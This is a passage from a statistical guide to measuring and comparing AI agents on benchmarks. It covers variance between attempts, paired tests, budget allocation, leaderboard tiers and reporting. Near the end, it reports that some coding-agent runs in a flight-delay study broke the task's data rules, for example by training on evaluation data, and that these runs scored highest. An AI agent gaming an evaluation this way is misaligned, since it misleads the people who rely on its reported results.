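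They argue that when a developer replaces a component of a larger system with a more accurate one, the gain is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation also rises. On GAIA Level 3, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and a correlation of 0.629, compared with 6.6% and 0.304 for GPT-4o. They take this to mean that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate.

But the correlation is a ratio, and it can rise because the between-query variance has grown. The identity recovers the variation between attempts:

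within = m(1 − m) × (1 − intraclass correlation)

Doubling the result gives the chance that two attempts at the same question have different outcomes, since that chance is 2p(1 − p) for each question. Both models in the table had web search.

| Questions and model | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Within | Chance that two attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.077 | 15% |
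| GAIA Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.053 | 11% |
| GAIA Level 2, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.060 | 12% |
| GAIA Level 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.063 | 13% |
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.043 | 9% |
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.092 | 18% |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.061 | 12% |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.088 | 18% |

GPT-5 has a higher correlation than GPT-4o on all three GAIA levels, but its attempts agree more often only on Level 1. On Level 2, the two models' attempts agree almost equally often. On Level 3, GPT-5's correlation is double GPT-4o's, but its attempts also vary about twice as much. GPT-4o looks inconsistent by this measure on Level 3 because it fails nearly every question, so its success rate differs little between questions.

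Mustahsan and colleagues are right in the sense that GPT-5 is more consistent than GPT-4o relative to what its accuracy allows. With 6.6% accuracy, GPT-4o can't have a within-query variance above 0.062, and it reached 70% of that maximum, while GPT-5 reached only 37% of its own. However, a developer whose software depends on the answers will see outcomes change from one attempt to the next twice as often with GPT-5 as with GPT-4o. The accuracy gain is credible because the 95% intervals, 1.0% to 12.2% for GPT-4o and 28.1% to 60.4% for GPT-5, are far apart.

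When two agents have the same accuracy on the same questions, the one with the higher correlation always varies less between attempts, so the correlation works as a tiebreaker there, as Mustahsan and colleagues suggest. It can be misleading when accuracies differ. In the LeetCode results, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same correlation, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's attempts vary more than twice as much. A high correlation also doesn't mean that every query's result is stable. Claude Sonnet 5.5's three runs on the engineering tasks had a correlation of 0.93, yet Momeni and colleagues found considerable variation on several individual designs.

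The correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues report fall as attempts are added, for example from 0.428 with two attempts to 0.304 with 64 for GPT-4o on Level 3. They attribute this to regression to the mean and advise 8 to 16 attempts for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. But much of the decline comes from their formula, which treats the variance of the observed rates as the between-query variance without subtracting the within-query variance divided by the number of attempts. Starting from the 64-attempt results for GPT-5, this omission alone would produce two-attempt correlations of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.69 on the three levels, which are the values they reported. Zhou and colleagues subtract the term, and their estimates were off by about 0.10 on average with two attempts per problem, compared with 0.08 with all five. Most of the remaining error came from having few problems.

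The paper also includes a standard error formula that pools all attempts. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, this formula would give an interval of about ±1.5 points, but the paper reports ±8.5 points, which is about what the correct calculation gives.

### Dividing a budget between queries and attempts

A tester with a fixed number of attempts and plenty of queries should try as many queries as possible, once each. Because M × n is fixed, within/(M × n) stays the same however the tester divides the attempts, and only a larger M reduces between/M. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 attempts and a between-query variance five times the within-query variance. Compared with 40 attempts at each of ten queries, four attempts at each of 100 lower the standard error by 68%, and one attempt at each of 400 would lower it by 83%.

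New queries usually cost money, because somebody has to write each one and check its grader. If M queries with n attempts each use up the whole budget, then M = budget / (query cost + n × attempt cost), and the variance of the score becomes:

(between + within/n) × (query cost + n × attempt cost) / budget

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on n. One is n × between × attempt cost, which grows with n, and the other is within × query cost / n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and solving for n gives the rule that Zhou and colleagues use:

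n = √[(within × query cost) / (between × attempt cost)]

In their data, the within-problem variance was about 0.28 times the between-problem variance, so five attempts per problem are best when a new problem costs about 90 times as much as an attempt. They say repetition becomes worthwhile at a cost ratio of about 3.5, where the formula gives n = 1. But attempts come in whole numbers, and comparing n = 1 with n = 2 in the variance formula shows that a second attempt is worthwhile only when a new problem costs more than about seven times as much as an attempt.

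Agents change both ratios. Suppose a new query costs $300 and an attempt costs $3. The rule gives about five attempts per query with the LeetCode components, and ten if the two components are equal, which was roughly true on average in the SWE-bench runs. If long tasks raise the cost of an attempt to $75, the rule gives two attempts per query with equal components.

The exact number of attempts matters little. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if a tester makes five attempts and problems are ten times cheaper than assumed, the interval is 9% wider than the best possible. If problems are ten times more expensive, it is 1.3% wider.

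A tester who only wants the average on an existing benchmark can make it more precise only by running more attempts, which help most on queries with mixed results. In the ten-query example, query 8 has a 70% success rate and accounts for nearly half of the within-query variance. Another 20 attempts at query 8 would lower the standard error for these exact queries from 1.5 to 1.3 points, while spreading them over all ten queries would lower it to 1.4. However many attempts query 8 receives, it must still count for a tenth of the score.

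Extra queries reduce the standard error less if they resemble the existing ones. Miller calculated standard errors that allow for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one that treats questions as independent. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, it was nearly twice the one that treats questions as independent. A coding benchmark that takes dozens of issues from one software project probably has the same problem.

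Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested ways of spending a budget on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from Messing's plan, which added new questions first. Asking each question once with a single prompt worked well, but the error stopped falling when the questions ran out. Messing's plan switched to rewording the prompt at that point, and at larger budgets it had about half the error of the single-prompt method.

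Repeated attempts with one prompt can't average out the effect of that prompt, and Messing treats an agent's harness the same way. The grader can matter even more. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark judged by language models, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the score's variance. Using three prompts and three judges without repetition lowered the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the basic design. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as the basic design and lowered the standard error by only another 5%.

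Repeated attempts help more when the tester is comparing two models on the same queries. A query that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the between-query variance. Wang found that, across more than 100,000 pairs of models, variation between attempts typically made up most of the remaining variance.

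## Comparing two models on a small benchmark with fixed seeds

The tester from the ten-query example now runs a second model in the same harness, again with 20 attempts at each query.

| Query | First model, successes | Second model, successes | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | +15 points |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −5 points |
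| 7 | 2 | 5 | +15 points |
| 8 | 14 | 12 | −10 points |
| 9 | 19 | 20 | +5 points |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The mean success rate rises from 28.5% to 30.5%, and the median doubles from 5% to 10%. But if the second model had solved query 4 once instead of three times, both medians would have been 5%.

### Subtracting query by query

Let A and B be the two models' scores. The variance of the gap between them is:

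Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two scores move together. It is zero if the models attempt separately drawn sets of queries. If they attempt the same queries and tend to fail on the same ones, it is positive, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

For the task population, the standard errors of the two scores are 13.3 and 13.0 points. A tester who ignores the covariance gets a standard error of √(13.3² + 13.0²), or 18.6 points, for the gap. The easiest way to include the covariance is to subtract the two success rates on each query and treat the ten differences as the data. The differences have a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 7.9, so the same attempts give a standard error of 7.9/√10, or 2.5 points. Pairing reduces the standard error this much because the two models' success rates have a correlation of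 0.98 across the queries.

The gap of 2 points is smaller than its standard error. The 95% interval runs from −3.6 to 7.6 points, using the t distribution because the spread was estimated from only ten differences. The results therefore don't establish that either model is better or that the two are equal, since a 7-point lead for the second model would also fit the data.

For these exact queries, the standard error of the gap is 2.3 points, almost as large as the 2.5 points for the task population. Randomness between attempts could therefore explain nearly all of the variation in the differences. With one attempt per query, the standard error from this randomness alone is 10.5 points. If the observed rates are the true ones, the second model would lead in 37% of comparisons between single runs and the first in 24%, and they would tie in the rest.

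Real pairs of models are seldom this similar. In an example by Miller, two models' success probabilities are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so without run noise, pairing lowers the variance of the difference on one query from 1/6 to 1/12. (Miller gives 1/9 because of an arithmetic slip.)

Wang found that on real benchmarks, with one attempt per query, the paired standard error of the gap between two models is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score, √(m(1 − m)/M) for a mean of m on M queries. This is about 30% less than the unpaired standard error. Pairing does not remove run noise, because the noise on each query is independent between the two models, so the gain from pairing is much larger when the tester also averages over repeated attempts.

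The table shows Wang's estimates for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when both models solve about half.

| Method | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many attempts | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 8 points |
| Paired and averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two ways of training a model from the same starting point. The paired gap was 1.7 standard errors with one attempt per query and 3.5 after averaging each model's results over five consecutive saved versions. But the averaged figure describes a stretch of training, not any one version that a developer could release.

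### What shared seeds can cancel

Using the same environment seeds for both models extends the pairing by giving them the same randomly generated tasks, so an easy draw helps both. Statisticians who run simulations call this common random numbers.

For example, a query's seed might produce an easy map half the time and a hard map otherwise, with both models succeeding 90% of the time on the easy map and 10% on the hard one. If each model gets a separately drawn map, the difference between one attempt by each has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If they share a map, the probability that both succeed is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, so the covariance is 0.41 − 0.5² = 0.16 and the variance falls to 0.18. But if the map that is easy for one model were hard for the other, the covariance would be −0.16, and sharing would raise the variance to 0.82.

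How consistently the same tasks are hard for different models depends on the environment. In RevengeBench, where agents reconstruct hidden game-playing programs, Rahmani and colleagues compared the scores of 12 models on the same programs in five games. The intraclass correlation between models was 0.58 in Poker, 0.32 in BattleSnake, 0.20 in Halite, 0.11 in RobotRumble and 0.07 in RoboCode. If two models' scores have equal variances and are correlated at these levels, pairing the scores by program lowers the standard error of the difference in means by about 35% in Poker but only 4% in RoboCode.

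Noise from the agent also limits what sharing can achieve. Rahmani and colleagues ran one model five times with the same hidden programs and opponents in every round. In Halite, the intraclass correlation between these repeats was only 0.07, so how hard a program was for the model in one run barely predicted how hard it would be in another.

Shared sampling seeds rarely help, because two models assign different probabilities to the next token and the same random numbers soon lead to different tokens. Wang notes that fixing the sampling seed works only on exactly the same model. So there is no reason to pair the two models' attempts by number, and Wang's estimators in effect use every combination of their attempts at a query.

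A comparison at one sampling seed may not hold at other seeds. In the ten-query example, the gap between single runs of the two models would vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. Rerunning a deterministic system with the same seeds would only reproduce the same gap.

Picking the best seed is worse because it biases the score upward. If the tester runs the first model with five seeds and reports the highest score, the expected result is 35.4%, well above the second model's true average of 30.5%. Reporting the best of five for both models is still unfair, because the second model's scores vary more from run to run and so rise more. The expected scores become 35.4% and 39.3%, which widens the gap from 2.0 to 3.9 points.

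### Tests for a few skewed queries

A significance test calculates a p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant. The usual tests can be unreliable when there are few queries and both models almost always succeed or almost always fail on most of them.

**McNemar's test** needs one pass or fail per model on each query and uses only the queries on which the models disagree. If two models disagree on 20 queries out of 100, a 15–5 split gives a p-value of 4.1%, and a 14–6 split gives 11.5%.

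With five disagreements, the p-value can't be lower than 6.25%, even if all five favor the same model. The two models in the ten-query example would disagree on only about one query in a single run of each. Using the majority result of the 20 attempts doesn't help, because both models then pass queries 8, 9 and 10 and fail the rest. Entering 200 pairs of attempts into the test would create more disagreements, but the result would apply only to these ten queries and would depend on how the tester paired the attempts.

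**The paired bootstrap** draws ten queries at random with replacement from the benchmark's ten, keeping both models' results together for each query. It then recalculates the gap. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form an interval. In the example, this interval runs from about −2.5 to 7 points, nearly a fifth narrower than the t interval, because resampling understates the uncertainty when there are only ten queries. With a single run of each model, the models would have identical outcomes on all ten queries 26% of the time, and the bootstrap interval would then run from 0 to 0.

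Some testers also resample the attempts within each query, as Zhou and colleagues did for their programming problems. This counts the run noise twice, since the observed success rates already contain it. In the ten-query example, it raises the standard error from about 2.4 to 3.3 points. The effect was probably smaller in Zhou and colleagues' data, which had less run noise, but it could have hidden a few real differences between models.

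**A within-query permutation test** swaps the two models' labels on some of the queries and recalculates the gap. If the models are equally good, every arrangement of labels is equally likely. Five of the ten queries are ties, so only swaps on the other five change the gap, which gives 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. The gap is at least 2 points in either direction in 18 of them, so the p-value is 18/32, or 56%. The lowest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, so the difference would not have been significant at the 5% level even if the second model had done better on all five.

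Another version of the test shuffles the 40 individual attempts at each query between the two models. This allows far more arrangements and gives a p-value of about 52%. But it tests only whether the models have the same success probabilities on these ten queries, not on a wider population of queries.

**A hierarchical model** analyzes all the attempts together. A simple version is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = how easy the query is + the model's overall advantage + an adjustment for this model on this query

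This method handles unequal numbers of attempts well, and a prior keeps the estimates finite when a model always fails or always succeeds. In the example, though, queries 1, 2, 3 and 10 carry almost no information about the advantage, because on each of them both models always fail or both always succeed. The other six queries aren't enough to establish how large the adjustments usually are, so the answer depends heavily on the prior. The advantage is also measured in log-odds, where a rise from 1% to 3% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 75%. To get the difference in average success rate, the tester has to convert the fitted values back to probabilities and average them over the queries.

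Researchers disagree about whether a normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is good enough. Miller recommends it for evaluations with many questions and considers bootstrapping unnecessary in most cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many specialized benchmarks are too small for it. They simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and one answer per question. In paired comparisons on the smaller benchmarks, normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true gap much less often than they should have.

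Their alternative is a Bayesian model that estimates both success rates and the correlation between the models' answers. It did better, but it had an advantage because the simulation drew the true rates from the same distribution the method used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than normal-approximation intervals and often did better. They recommend the method for small benchmarks, and their evidence supports this for one attempt per query. With 20 attempts per query, a t interval on the ten differences is reasonable and much simpler, though ten differences are too few to check the assumption that they are roughly normal.

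### How large a comparison has to be

The power of a comparison is the chance that it detects a real gap of a given size. With 80% power at the 5% level, the smallest gap it can detect is about 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance, and 0.84, for power. In Miller's formula, with M queries and n attempts by each model at each query, this is:

detectable gap = 2.8 × √[(D + W_A/n + W_B/n) / M]

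W_A and W_B are the two models' within-query variances. D is the variance, across queries, of the difference between their success probabilities. If the comparison is only about these queries, the D term is omitted.

In the ten-query example, W_A + W_B is 0.11 and D is about 0.0007, so the detectable gap is 7 points. Detecting a true gap of 2 points would take far more data.

| Target | Queries | Attempts per query | Attempts per model |
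|---|---|---|---|
| These exact queries | 10 | 216 | 2,160 |
| Task population | About 120 | 20 | About 2,400 |
| Task population | About 2,170 | 1 | About 2,170 |

Comparing the models on the task population takes the fewest attempts when each query is tried once, but in this example that reduces the number of attempts by only about a tenth and requires 18 times as many queries. The two models are so similar that nearly all the noise comes from the attempts, and another attempt at an old query reduces that noise as much as an attempt at a new one. If the models had different strengths, D would be larger and new queries would help more. The estimate of D is very rough because it comes from ten queries.

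If new queries are free and only attempts cost money, one attempt at each of as many queries as possible is also the most precise design for measuring a paired gap, because D/M shrinks only when M grows. On a fixed set of queries, more attempts can still help. In another of Miller's examples, where two models answer 198 questions, the detectable gap falls from 12.9 points with one attempt per question to 6.8 with ten, once the variance is corrected to 1/12.

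Large gaps can be detected with few runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a gap of 2 points takes 9 runs of each agent, and a gap of 1 point takes 36. By the same calculation, a gap of 5 points takes only two runs at the typical run-to-run spread, and a gap of 10 points takes one. With their noisiest agent, 5 points takes three runs and 10 points still takes one. These counts account for run-to-run noise on the 500 queries of SWE-bench Verified, but not for the choice of queries. Wang's rule of thumb includes both, and gives a standard error for the gap of about 2.1 points with one run of each model and success rates near 35%. A true gap of 5 points would then be significant about two times in three, and a gap of 10 points nearly every time.

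Models are much harder to compare on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the program by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each. The six average AUCs spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between identical runs.

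When they compared averages of three runs for two combinations with the same model, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate the number of runs needed for each side with a standard approximation:

runs = 16 × (standard deviation between runs / gap)²

| Comparison | Gap in AUC | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller model | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Two agents on the larger model | 0.0067 | 39 |
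| Two agents on the smaller model | 0.0039 | 113 |

The larger model led by more than seven standard errors in the full data, but the smaller model would still come out ahead in 28% of comparisons that used one run of each. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked the widest agent gap on each model after seeing the results, so a typical pair of agents would take even more runs to tell apart.

These run counts don't apply directly to a benchmark score. Averaging over many tasks reduces run noise, so if 50 tasks all had the same gap and spread as this one, about three passes through the benchmark would be enough, instead of 113 runs of a single task. The gap would actually vary between tasks, and a study of one task can't measure that variation. A few runs can also be enough to compare other outcomes, such as cost. With the same model and three runs per agent, the same job cost an average of $0.08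 through the agent pi and $1.86 through Claude Code at list prices.

The flight-delay runs show another danger of reporting the best run. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. The seven highest-scoring runs were among those ten.

### Leaderboards have tiers

Leaderboards rank entries by score even when the gaps between them are much smaller than the noise. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-analyzed the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer use. They found that no two neighbors in any of the three rankings differed significantly, though the OSWorld-Verified comparison covered only the seven agents with per-task results.

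They grouped the agents into tiers. The first tier starts with the highest-scoring agent and adds the others in order of score until one is significantly worse than the tier's top agent. That agent then starts the next tier. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would too often find differences that weren't real. To prevent this, they shuffled agent labels within tasks and recorded the largest gap, in standard errors, between any two agents. They counted a real gap as significant only if it was large compared with those largest chance gaps. In simulations with ten equally good agents, this procedure wrongly put them in more than one tier 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for a simpler correction.

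The top ten agents form one tier on SWE-bench Verified, one on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and two on OSWorld-Verified, where two agents lead the rest. Dong and colleagues calculate that their test has 80% power for gaps of about 6.3 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest gap between neighbors is 1.4 points, and the top ten span 3.6 points. In September 2024, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers.

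A shared tier doesn't prove that agents are equally good, and the boundaries between tiers are uncertain. When Dong and colleagues resampled the SWE-bench tasks, the top ten split into two tiers 59% of the time. Most neighbors in the LeetCode ranking by Zhou and colleagues also couldn't be separated, which likewise suggests that small differences in rank may not reflect real differences in performance.

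Error margins on a leaderboard can understate the uncertainty. Wang objects that the confidence intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper include only the noise between runs, so they are too narrow for claims about command-line work in general.

More attempts also can't correct a faulty grader. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across the top 30 agents. Applying these tests shrank the top tier of those 30 from 23 agents to five. It also reversed the order of eight of the 18 neighboring pairs with different scores, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. So the stricter tests helped identify the leading group, but the order of neighboring agents remained mostly noise.

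Recording a graded score, not just pass or fail, can separate models without adding queries. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the top ten models form three tiers by contest score. When Dong and colleagues reduced each result to whether the model beat the median human, all ten fell into one tier. On one Terminal-Bench task about speeding up a program, three models passed every time, but one had a median speedup of 10.9 times and the other two 1.3. But on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, Dong and colleagues found three tiers with their graded score and four with pass/fail, because a few extreme values made the graded score noisier.

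### Planning and reporting a comparison

1. **Choose the smallest gap that would change a decision, and the target.** A developer might switch models for a gain of 5 points but not for 2. The plan should also specify whether the gap concerns these exact queries or the wider kind of task.

2. **Keep everything except the model the same.** Both models need the same harness version, tools, limits and grader, and the result applies to that harness. In the flight-delay study, moving to the larger model raised the AUC by 0.0152 with the agent pi but by only 0.0055 with OpenCode.

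3. **Run a pilot.** Two or three attempts per query with both models, as Zhou and colleagues suggest for a single model, give rough values for the detectable-gap formula. If the detectable gap is larger than the one that matters, the benchmark needs more queries, more attempts or a graded score. If none of these is affordable, the comparison can't settle the question.

4. **Fix the seeds and the number of attempts in advance.** Both models should get the same list of environment seeds, with several seeds for each query if the benchmark allows it. Each attempt should have a new sampling seed. Every planned seed counts in the average, and the tester shouldn't stop early because the p-value has just fallen below 5%.

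5. **Alternate between the models.** If one model runs on Monday and the other on Tuesday, a busy server or a changed website can look like a difference between them. Alternating attempts spreads such problems over both.

6. **Check the attempts before comparing scores.** The tester should look for broken queries, leftover state and rule-breaking in both models' attempts, preferably without knowing which model made them.

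7. **Use the test named in the plan.** For one attempt on a few hundred queries or more, McNemar's test is adequate if the models disagree on enough of them. For one attempt on a small benchmark, the paired Bayesian method is safer. For repeated attempts, the tester can analyze the differences in success rate query by query. Comparing more than two models calls for a correction for the number of pairs.

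8. **Publish the gap and the data behind it.** Miller recommends reporting each paired difference with its standard error, interval and correlation. The report should also give the target, the seeds and both models' success counts on every query, so that readers can run another test. For the ten-query example, the main line could be: "Second model minus first: +2.0 points (standard error 2.5; 95% interval −3.6 to +7.6 for the task population; 10 queries, 20 attempts each; correlation 0.98)."
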